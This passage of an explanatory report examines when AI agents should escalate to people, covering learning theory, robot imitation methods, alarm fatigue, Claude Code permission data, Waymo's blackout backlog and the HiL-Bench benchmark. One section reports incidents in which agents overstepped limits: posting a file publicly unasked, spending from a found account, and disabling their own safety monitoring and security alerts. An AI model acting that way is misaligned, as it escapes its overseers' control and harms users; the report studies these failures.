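The way out is to assume that the mentor follows a rule the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. "Pay bills below a certain amount and hold the rest" is such a rule, provided that nobody can choose the amounts too precisely in order to trick the agent. Formally, the rule must belong to a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the inputs are spread out enough. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers a class of rules can fit. Under this assumption, Plaut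 and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both fall to zero:

1. Keep a weight for each rule the mentor might be following. Ask at random now and then, and lower the weight of the rules that predicted the mentor's answer wrongly.
2. In an ordinary round, pick a rule at random, favoring those with more weight, and see what action it proposes.
3. Find the most similar input on record for which the mentor chose that action. If it is close enough, act. Otherwise, ask and record the answer.

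The first two steps limit the number of mistakes and the third limits the damage from each. If the chosen rule proposes paying despite the court order, the agent has to find a similar case in which the director chose to pay rather than hold the money.

The third step assumes local generalization, meaning that knowledge carries over between similar situations. Under this assumption, copying the mentor's answer from another input changes the payoff by at most *L* times the distance between the inputs, for some constant *L*. If *L* is 0.1 and the nearest input the mentor has answered is 0.02 away, copying that answer adds at most 0.002 to the risk of catastrophe.

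### Irreversible choices with something to gain

An invoice agent could avoid many disasters by paying nobody, but it also has to get bills paid. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore add rewards. Their example of the difficulty is a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can't ask for help has no way to tell which is which before making its only choice.

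Some earlier theories avoided this problem by judging an agent only on how well it did from wherever it ended up. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, since no action there is better than any other. The 2025 paper instead compares the total rewards of the mentor and the agent when each runs separately from the same starting point.

The same kind of algorithm still works. Once the agent reaches a situation the mentor would have avoided, it can lose at most one unit of reward in each remaining round. Plaut and colleagues prove that the total shortfall over *T* rounds is at most *T* + 1 times the upper bound on regret in the catastrophe problem. Since that bound falls to zero as *T* grows, so does the average shortfall per round. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, so an agent could eventually ask about every one.

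An agent that will act more often needs closer precedents, because small risks add up. If a single number describes each situation, the greatest distance at which the agent may act alone is 0.1 for 100 rounds and 0.01 for 10,000. Describing situations with more numbers makes close precedents much harder to find. Leaving out constant factors, the limit on questions in a million rounds grows like this:

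| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Questions | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

Plaut and colleagues concede that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting the agent with a set of past decisions, so that it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

### An agent that plans for the worst

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that plans for the worst case instead of the average. The agent weights many world models by how probable each one is. It takes the most probable models until together they cover a set share of its belief, say 95%, and then chooses the plan whose worst result among those models is best.

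Suppose the agent is considering a payment to the supplier named in the court order:

| World model | Weight | Value of paying | Value of holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order doesn't cover this payment | 90% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| The order covers this payment | 6% | 0 | 0.7 |

The remaining 4% is spread over other models. Averaged over the first two models, paying is worth 0.94 and holding 0.79, so an agent maximizing expected value would pay. A 95% pessimistic agent holds, because the worst case is 0 for paying and 0.7 for holding. An 85% pessimistic agent would consider only the first model and pay.

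The agent decides whether to ask by randomly drawing a world model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and using them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It asks if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor's estimated value is 0.95, the agent's worst-case value is 0.7, and the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the agent asks with a probability of 12.5%. It always asks if every action has a worst-case value of zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks falls to zero.

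Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if its designers can't describe that event. For any event that has never happened, one of the agent's models matches reality until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against this model more than against the true one, because the two agree until the event happens. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering the zero-reward model, its worst-case reward for causing the event is zero, so it will do something else or ask for help.

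The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If the doom model starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000, a 99.99% pessimistic agent has at most a 10% chance of causing the event for the first time without the mentor. With the same starting weight, the theorem gives no protection for a 95% pessimistic agent. The agent also avoids doing harmless and useful things for the first time, such as paying a new supplier, until the mentor has done them.

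The two approaches have different weaknesses:

| | Plaut and colleagues | Cohen and Hutter |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks when | It has no close precedent for the proposed action | The mentor might do better than the agent's own worst case |
| It needs | A reliable measure of similarity and a learnable mentor | A set of models that includes the true environment and the mentor |
| Main obstacle | Too many questions in complex environments | Too much computation, and no limit on how long learning takes |

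### When the similarity measure or the mentor is wrong

Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one measuring 3 mm and the other 3.1 mm. They look almost identical, but if the risk of cancer rises sharply for spots above 3 mm, it is dangerous to treat the larger one like the smaller. A forged bill that closely copies a real one poses the same problem.

The algorithm needs a perfect measure of the distance between inputs, which the researchers compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Without local generalization, one wrong action could be fatal, and they prove that even a learnable mentor isn't enough for a guarantee. An overly sensitive distance measure is safer, since treating similar cases as different only makes the agent ask more questions.

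The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the finance director made a fatal mistake in one round out of 1,000 on average, an agent that copied the director perfectly would have zero regret and a 63% chance of catastrophe within 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent for that purpose. They also assume that the mentor's rule never changes. If the firm changes its payment policy, the agent can no longer rely on the director's old answers, even for cases that look similar.

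Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognize a dangerous series of actions, even one the mentor would never take. It is therefore safer for an agent to ask what the mentor would do than to ask for approval of its own plan. In both theories, the mentor chooses the action.

### Acting when the action can be undone

Unfamiliarity is a weaker reason to ask for help when the agent can undo its action. Suppose it has to enter a new kind of expense in the firm's accounts and has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong category. If correcting the entry costs $15, trying costs $4.50 on average, much less than the $20 it costs to ask.

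However, the action has to be reversible in practice. If 10% of wrong entries go unnoticed until the accounts close, at $2,000 each, they add $60 to the expected cost of acting alone, and the agent should ask. An agent should act alone in an unfamiliar situation only if it has good reason to think that somebody will notice a mistake in time and that undoing it will be cheap.

Judging reversibility is hard in a new situation. Plaut and colleagues describe a method by Grinsztajn and others for learning it from the order of events. If one situation always comes before another in the records, the agent infers that it can't return from the second to the first. For example, if a payment is always "scheduled" before it is "sent", the agent infers that a sent payment can't go back to being scheduled. This method requires records, so an agent without any should treat an action as irreversible unless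 it learns otherwise from a person or reliable documentation.

### A working rule from robotics

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) described a practical rule for asking for help before Plaut and colleagues developed their theory. Its robots learn by copying a person, and they ask that person to take over when their score for either novelty or risk is too high. The robot measures novelty by ensemble disagreement. Risk is 1 minus the robot's estimated chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less.

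The risk test is for familiar situations where mistakes are easy to make. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The robot had reached the cylinder many times, so it was familiar, but the ring often got stuck against the cylinder's side. Similarly, an invoice agent may have made dozens of foreign transfers, but a wrong digit can still send the next one to a stranger.

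Hoque and colleagues set both thresholds according to how often the supervisor is willing to step in. If that is 1% of steps, each threshold is the score that only 1% of the robot's past states exceeded. The test for handing control back is stricter, requiring the robot's proposed action to be close to the supervisor's and its risk to be below the median of past states. Without this stricter test, a robot whose risk hovered around the threshold would keep interrupting the supervisor.

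After training with both tests, the robot completed the ring task alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when the researchers removed either test. This comparison overstates the value of the risk test, because the robot trained without it also received far less help, about 8 human actions per training attempt instead of 44. When a person was available after training, the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts with both tests, 18 without the risk test and 12 without the novelty test.

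The researchers then had ten people supervise three simulated robots. With the three methods in which the robots asked for help, the participants played a memory card game between requests. With the fourth, HG-DAgger, they watched the robots constantly and decided for themselves when to step in:

| Method | Times a person took over | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
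| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger ask for help when they predict that the robot's action would differ from the person's. That difference is harmless when a gripper is moving through empty space but serious when it is closing on an object, which may be why ThriftyDAgger did better. This result comes from ten people and one simulated task, which is limited evidence for a general conclusion.

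### From novelty to signs of failure

Later work in robotics has relied less on novelty. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that ThriftyDAgger works only as well as its estimates of novelty and risk. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show that in a driving simulator, ensemble disagreement failed to trigger a request for help when the car in front swerved, and wrongly triggered one on a curve that the agent could already handle.

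The AIM method learns to predict when an expert would step in. It trains a score to be low for the expert's actions and high for the agent's when the two differ, then spreads high scores back to the situations that lead to those differences. After 2,000 steps of expert help, the agent completed 82% of drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. The experts were neural networks, though, and a tired or inconsistent person would be harder to predict.

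*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses lack of progress instead of novelty to decide when a robot should ask for help. A separate vision model estimates how much of the task the robot has completed. The robot asks for help if its progress clearly falls over 75 steps or shows no upward trend over 225. The same settings worked for eight tasks, four of them on a real robot arm. Over two rounds of training on the real tasks, the average success rate rose from 49% to 64%, compared with 53% for ThriftyDAgger and 55% for Diff-DAgger, which asks for help when the robot's own control model is uncertain. Each method's rate is based on 20 attempts per task, so one attempt changes the rate for a single task by 5 points. The two older methods also often asked for help during attempts that were going well.

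Li and colleagues acknowledge that, under their method, a robot asks for help only after something has started to go wrong, which makes the method unsuitable when failures are dangerous or hard to undo. Their robots could safely wait because a dropped block can be picked up again. Waiting is often unsafe for an invoice agent, since sending money to a fraudster looks like progress on its task. The success of these newer methods is therefore weak evidence against using novelty as a reason to ask for help where mistakes are irreversible.

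### The flaw in a fixed budget

A budget is easy to set, but it has nothing to do with how many cases need a person. Suppose the firm receives 50 bills a day and the agent always asks about the 4% with the highest scores:

| | Ordinary day | Day of a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Bills that need a person | 0 | 12 |
| Questions with a fixed budget | 2 | 2 |
| Missed escalations | 0 | At least 10 |
| Questions with accurate estimates and a cost-based threshold | 0 | 12 |

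ThriftyDAgger is less rigid than this, because it takes its thresholds from all past states. On the first day of a fraud, it could exceed its budget and ask about all 12 bills. But the forged bills enter the record and raise the threshold. With 1,000 past bills and a 4% budget, the threshold is around the 40th-highest score. After 100 forged bills that all score higher than the earlier ones, it is around the 44th-highest of 1,100, which is the score of a forged bill. The agent would then ask about fewer than half of further forged bills like these. AIM has a similar weakness, since it asks about roughly the top 5% of scores.

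Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could vary over time, such as being lower at night when fewer people are available. That matches the number of questions to the staff on duty, but forged bills can arrive at night too. It would be better to decide which bills need an answer by the cost of an error, and let staff capacity affect only how long those bills wait. If the director can answer only two questions on the day of the fraud, the agent should hold the other ten bills. The firm might owe a few late fees, but it wouldn't pay ten forged bills because the agent had run out of questions.

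## The people who answer, and what deployed systems show

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and 10 of them need a person. A detector that catches 90% of the 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,990 will send about 209 requests a day. Only nine of these need a person, so whoever answers them gets about 22 needless requests for each useful one.

Making the detector more sensitive hardly helps. If it caught all 10 cases, only 10 of the 210 requests would matter. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% helps much more, because it leaves about 29 requests, and 9 of them matter.

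The person's error rate depends partly on the agent, because people pay less attention after a long run of needless requests. The earlier threshold calculations took that rate as given.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Intensive care monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, oxygen level or other reading leaves a set range. According to research cited in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, 86% to 99.5% of these alarms are false, and nurses have to respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a higher count, 950 to 987 a day, but a much lower share of false alarms, 15.3%.

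The shares may differ partly because an accurate alarm can still be useless. For example, a patient's oxygen level may dip and then recover within seconds, before anyone needs to act. An agent's question can likewise be useless when the agent is uncertain but the answer makes no difference.

Under this load nurses become less responsive, which researchers call alarm fatigue. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured how nurses in intensive care responded to each alarm. At first, they responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms, meaning that they checked the alarm, interpreted the signs and dealt with the cause or told a doctor. They answered the rest late, ignored them, or silenced or switched them off without investigating. After the researchers introduced a manual on managing alarms, the share rose to 46.9%, still less than half. The US Food and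 Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related deaths, according to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*.

Hospitals can reduce needless alarms by adjusting the alarm limits to each patient. But nurses may not do this because of competing demands and alarm fatigue itself, as Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) point out in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*. Similarly, the finance director could be too busy answering the invoice agent's questions to write the rule that would prevent them.

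### How people answer approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company began replacing these prompts with a classifier that automatically blocks irreversible or destructive actions and those aimed outside the user's own environment.

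Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many were clicking without reading, and gives it as a reason for the change. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 96% of the requests in the example at the start of this section, where 200 of the 209 are harmless.

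An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands:

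| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

At this level of attention, human review adds almost nothing to the classifier. If a person had reviewed every command the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

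Anthropic was making a case for its own product, and the test has limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would block harmless ones. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so real users could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

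If the person answering the 209 requests did no better than these testers, they would stop only about one of the nine dangerous actions among them. The detector would catch 90% of all dangerous actions, but the detector and the person together would stop only 12%.

Many people turn permission prompts off, much as a nurse might switch off an alarm that keeps being wrong. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

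### What usage data shows about agents that ask

Permission prompts come from a fixed rule, but Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares these stops with interruptions by people in 500,000 interactive sessions. Claude models classified the sessions.

Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Both happened more on complex tasks, but the agent's questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These were the most common reasons:

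| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
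| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of the agent's stops were about how to do the work, and only 11% were requests for approval. The 12% about missing credentials are encouraging, because the PocketOS agent failed to ask in that situation. When people interrupted the agent, 32% of the interruptions supplied context or corrections. Some of these may have been missed escalations, where the agent should have asked first.

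As people gain experience with Claude Code, they manually approve fewer of its actions but interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway.

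Monitoring an agent works only if a person is present. In a separate sample of about a million actions taken through Anthropic's public API, people were involved in at most 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. People therefore tend to be less involved in complex tasks, the kind on which the agent in Claude Code asks the most questions.

None of this shows whether the agent asked at the right moments. Suppose 100 turns out of 1,000 need a question. One agent asks in those 100, and another asks in 100 of the others. Both ask in 10% of turns, so their usage statistics look the same. Anthropic similarly warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it stops.

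Somebody has to review a sample of the turns in which an agent did not ask, and judge whether it should have, to tell the two agents apart. Benchmarks don't need this review because their designers use tasks where they already know when a question is needed.

### When every car asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request confirmation from staff that it has made the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many of these requests that a backlog formed.

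At first the cars mostly treated the dark intersections as four-way stops and drove on. By evening they were reaching more dark intersections and sending staff more requests. A Waymo representative told a city hearing that longer response times left some cars stopped at intersections, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Some robotaxis also blocked others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that staff may then need to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

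The backlog also affected people who needed Waymo's staff for other reasons. City dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency personnel once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders' vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

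A company can staff such a service cheaply as long as its cars need help at different times. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A simple model shows why a shared event is so much harder to handle. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 10 operators, and each operator can answer two requests a minute:

| | Ordinary day | Power cut | Power cut, twice the staff |
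|---|---|---|---|
| Each moving car asks once every | 100 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Requests per minute at the start | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Answers possible per minute | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Cars stuck once the line stops growing | Almost none | 600 | 200 |
| Wait for an answer | Seconds | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |

On an ordinary day the requests are independent, so their number varies little, usually between 7 and 13 a minute, and 10 operators are plenty. During the power cut, the line grows until 600 cars are stuck, because the other 400 then send no more than the 20 requests a minute that the operators can handle. Even with twice the staff, a fifth of the fleet is stuck.

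An office agent can have the same problem. If a bank used by most of the firm's suppliers closed, dozens of them might send new account details in the same week. The invoice agent would be right to stop and ask about each change, and the finance director would get months' worth of questions in a few days.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. As this outage continued, the company suspended its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also said it would revise its emergency procedures and training for first responders.

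Telling the whole fleet about a power cut is a good remedy, because one message replaces thousands of separate answers. Making the cars more decisive is less clearly safe. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could usually manage, but they don't show how many of the confirmation checks prevented a mistake.

The remedy is also specific to power cuts. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the outage an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argues that regulators should now require some proof that robotaxi companies could handle an earthquake.

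An operator can prepare for events that affect many cars at once without predicting each one. If 50 cars send requests about similar intersections within a few minutes, the software can group the requests and send them to someone with authority over the whole fleet. That person can give all the cars one answer or take them off the road. A wrong answer would reach every car, so this decision needs more care than confirming a single car's request.

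### Doubts that never became questions

Waymo's cars overloaded their staff by sending too many requests at once. OpenAI has described the opposite failure, in which agents had doubts and didn't ask. *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (ABC News, 2026) covers six reports of unexpected behavior that the company published in September 2026, along with a new framework for tracking such cases. In one, an agent needed an online source to cite, so it put a file on the public internet without asking the user. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that there were 19 cases by mid-October. In one of them, a model questioned whether it had permission to spend money from an account it had come across during a test, convinced itself that it did, and made the payment.

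Later that month OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One had earlier been told not to send messages during a search, and treated that as a reason to turn off alerts to the security team. OpenAI says this may be "benign" over-persistence, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet.

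The agents in these cases had already raised the right question in their reasoning, but they answered it themselves, in the way that let them finish the task. A better estimate of uncertainty might not have helped. If the finance director told the invoice agent not to send any emails that afternoon, the agent shouldn't take that as permission to switch off fraud alerts. When an agent has to stretch an instruction to cover a step, it should ask the person who gave it.

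A separate program could watch for this by halting an agent whenever it questions, in its written reasoning, whether it has permission. That would catch only doubts the agent writes down, and would add false alarms whenever the agent raised the question and answered it correctly. A collection of failures can't show how often agents stop and ask, but it does show that people may learn of a missed escalation very late. OpenAI added four cases in mid-October, all from June, and had discovered three of them only in August or September.

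### Asking less often about things that can be undone

The most direct way to reduce the load is to ask mainly about actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its public sample appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 80 of the 10,000 actions in the opening example would be irreversible. If those 80 included all 10 cases that need a person, applying the same detector only to them would produce about 10 requests, nine of which would matter.

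That is the best case. If five of the 10 actions were reversible, the agent would take those five without asking, and somebody would have to notice and correct them. Anthropic also judged each action in isolation, so its estimate could miss a series of small reversible steps that together do lasting damage.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of screening works in practice. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Even with the classifier, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

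Reversibility is also useful for ordering the remaining requests. A payment that leaves at noon should come before a bookkeeping entry that the director can correct next week. Unlike a fixed budget of questions, this ordering doesn't drop any requests on a busy day.

### Grouping requests and waiting safely

Requests that can wait take less time to answer in batches. Suppose each of the 209 requests takes a minute to answer, and the director needs two more minutes to get back to other work after every interruption. Answering them one at a time would take about 10.5 hours, compared with about 3.6 hours in four batches. But batching doesn't make the nine important requests easier to spot, and a long list with an "approve all" button could make them harder to find.

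Grouping requests that depend on the same fact works better. If 40 bills are waiting because one supplier has changed its bank account, the director needs to verify that account once instead of approving 40 payments. An agent can also combine decisions by presenting a plan before it starts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that people engage more with plans, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

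An agent that may have to wait for an answer needs a safe state to wait in. The invoice agent can hold the payment. A car can wait much longer parked at the curb than standing at an intersection, where it is already causing harm. A report from Senator Markey's office argues that remote assistance needs far more rigorous safeguards when the car has no human driver as backup.

If an agent has no safe state to wait in, a long line of questions means longer waits that do more harm. The cost rule from earlier would then lower the threshold for acting alone, and the agent would do so more often just when conditions are least familiar. A safe state avoids this by letting the agent wait with little harm. Designers should therefore decide in advance where the agent can stop, how it gets there and how long it can stay.

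### What a useful request contains

"Approve payment of $4,000?" is a poor request because the director can answer it without learning anything about the risk. The invoice agent could write this about the first packaging bill instead:

> This is our first payment to this supplier. The $4,000 matches the price the purchasing manager gave me, but nobody has confirmed the bank account. Could you call the supplier to confirm it, using the number in the signed contract, not the one on the bill? Payment is due Friday, but I am holding it until someone confirms the account.

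In this message, the agent tells the director what is unusual, what it has already checked and what remains to be found out. It asks for an action that can settle the doubt, which a yes or no can't do. It gives the deadline and explains what will happen if nobody answers. For a larger decision, the agent should attach the original documents. The handoff experiments by Ganz and colleagues suggest that it should also put its own reasoning last.

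The evidence for this format is mostly indirect, so a firm should test it on its own staff. It could do what Anthropic's vendor did and occasionally slip an invented bill with a changed bank account into the director's queue, with payment disabled. If the director approves it, the firm should check how many other requests came in that day and whether this one mentioned the changed account. It should then make the filter stricter if there were too many requests, or improve the message if it left out the change.

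## Testing whether agents ask at the right time

Planted cases can test the agent as well as the director, because whoever plants them knows which ones the agent should ask about. The share of tasks completed correctly is a poor score for this test. Suppose an agent handles 100 bills, and 20 of them lack a fact that only a person can supply, such as which of two accounts to pay. If the agent never asks and guesses right on half of those 20, it still handles 90 of the 100 correctly. An agent that asks nearly all the necessary questions might handle 99 correctly. The success rates differ by only nine points, although only the second agent can tell when to ask.

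### What each measure rewards

Here are five ways of handling those 100 bills, assuming that the person always answers correctly:

| Policy | Handled correctly | Escalation rate | Accuracy when acting alone | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 90 | 0% | 90% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Ask about 20 bills at random | 92 | 20% | 90% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Ask about the two most obvious cases | 91 | 2% | 91% | 100% | 10% | 18% |
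| Ask about everything | 100 | 100% | – | 20% | 100% | 33% |
| Ask about 18 of the 20, and 7 others | 99 | 25% | 99% | 72% | 90% | 80% |

The escalation rate is the share of cases in which the agent asks. An agent can meet any target rate by asking at random. Accuracy when acting alone means little without coverage, the share of cases the agent handles without asking. An agent given 100 bills could reach 100% accuracy at 1% coverage by handling only the easiest one and escalating the other 99.

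Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were necessary, and recall is the share of necessary questions that it asked. An agent can raise its precision by asking only when the need is obvious, and its recall by asking about everything. Trinh and colleagues combine the two in a score they call Ask-F1, the harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions to find four of the five gaps in a task, which gives it 80% recall and 8% precision. The ordinary average would be 44%, but Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

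Ask-F1 has weaknesses too. Asking about everything scores 33% in the table, better than asking about only the two obvious cases, and it would score 67% if half the bills needed a question. Scores are therefore not comparable between tests in which different shares of cases need a question. The formula also counts a relevant question again each time the agent repeats it. An agent that finds two of four gaps with two good questions and four useless ones scores 40%, but repeating one of the good questions six more times raises its score to 57%. The formula also gives a missed question about $80 the same weight as one about $19,000.

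Paired accuracy tests an agent on two versions of each task, one where it should go ahead and one where a single changed detail means it should stop. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Choosing at random scores at most 25% on average. An agent could still do well by learning to spot the traces that test designers leave when they edit a task. A high score also doesn't guarantee an acceptable number of false alarms. An agent that was right 95% of the time on each version would have a paired accuracy of about 90%, but at a firm where only 2% of bills need a person, most of its questions would still be needless.

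Regret is the gap between the agent's result and the best available one. It takes the costs of questions and errors into account, but it depends so heavily on them that changing them can change which agent scores better. If a question costs $20 and an error $80, never asking about the 100 bills costs $400 more than the ideal policy, and always asking costs $1,600 more. If an error costs $1,000, never asking costs $9,600 more than the ideal policy, so always asking becomes better.

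### Gaps that appear as the work proceeds

For HiL-Bench, published in April 2026, Trinh and colleagues had annotators introduce 1,131 gaps into 300 tasks from existing benchmarks, half software engineering and half database queries. Some tasks lack a necessary fact, such as a query that must count "quick pit stops" in motor races without a definition of "quick". Others contain a phrase with several meanings, such as countries "in the Middle East", or contradict themselves, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

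Human reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or by guessing a common default, which makes lucky guesses rare. Models that couldn't ask questions had to fail at least 95% of the time, and at least one model had to succeed about 90% of the time when it had all the missing information from the start.

To check that the gaps mostly become apparent during the work, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases.

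A language model stands in for the person who answers the agent's questions. It compares each question with a list of the task's gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". It rejects broad questions and fills only one gap at a time. In a check against human judgments, it recognized 91% of relevant questions, so it sometimes rejects a good one. But unlike most finance directors, it is always available and has the right answer to every gap.

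Each model had three attempts at a task and passed if one of them succeeded:

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to decide whether to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
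| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |

The models could do most of these tasks when they had the facts, so the low pass rates come mainly from failing to get them. But the pass rates overstate this failure, because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. Suppose a database task has four gaps and the agent finds each with a probability of 61%, independently of the others. It finds all four in about 14% of attempts, and at least one of three attempts succeeds 36% of the time, close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved. To find all four in 90% of attempts, it would have to find each gap with a probability of about 97%.

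### Noticing a gap and submitting anyway

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts and found that the failures differed by model family. The GPT models usually acted confidently on a wrong belief. In one task, GPT-5.4 used a database column called "economic_resilience" in its query even though the documentation stated that the column did not exist. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per database task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 on average, most of them too broad or irrelevant.

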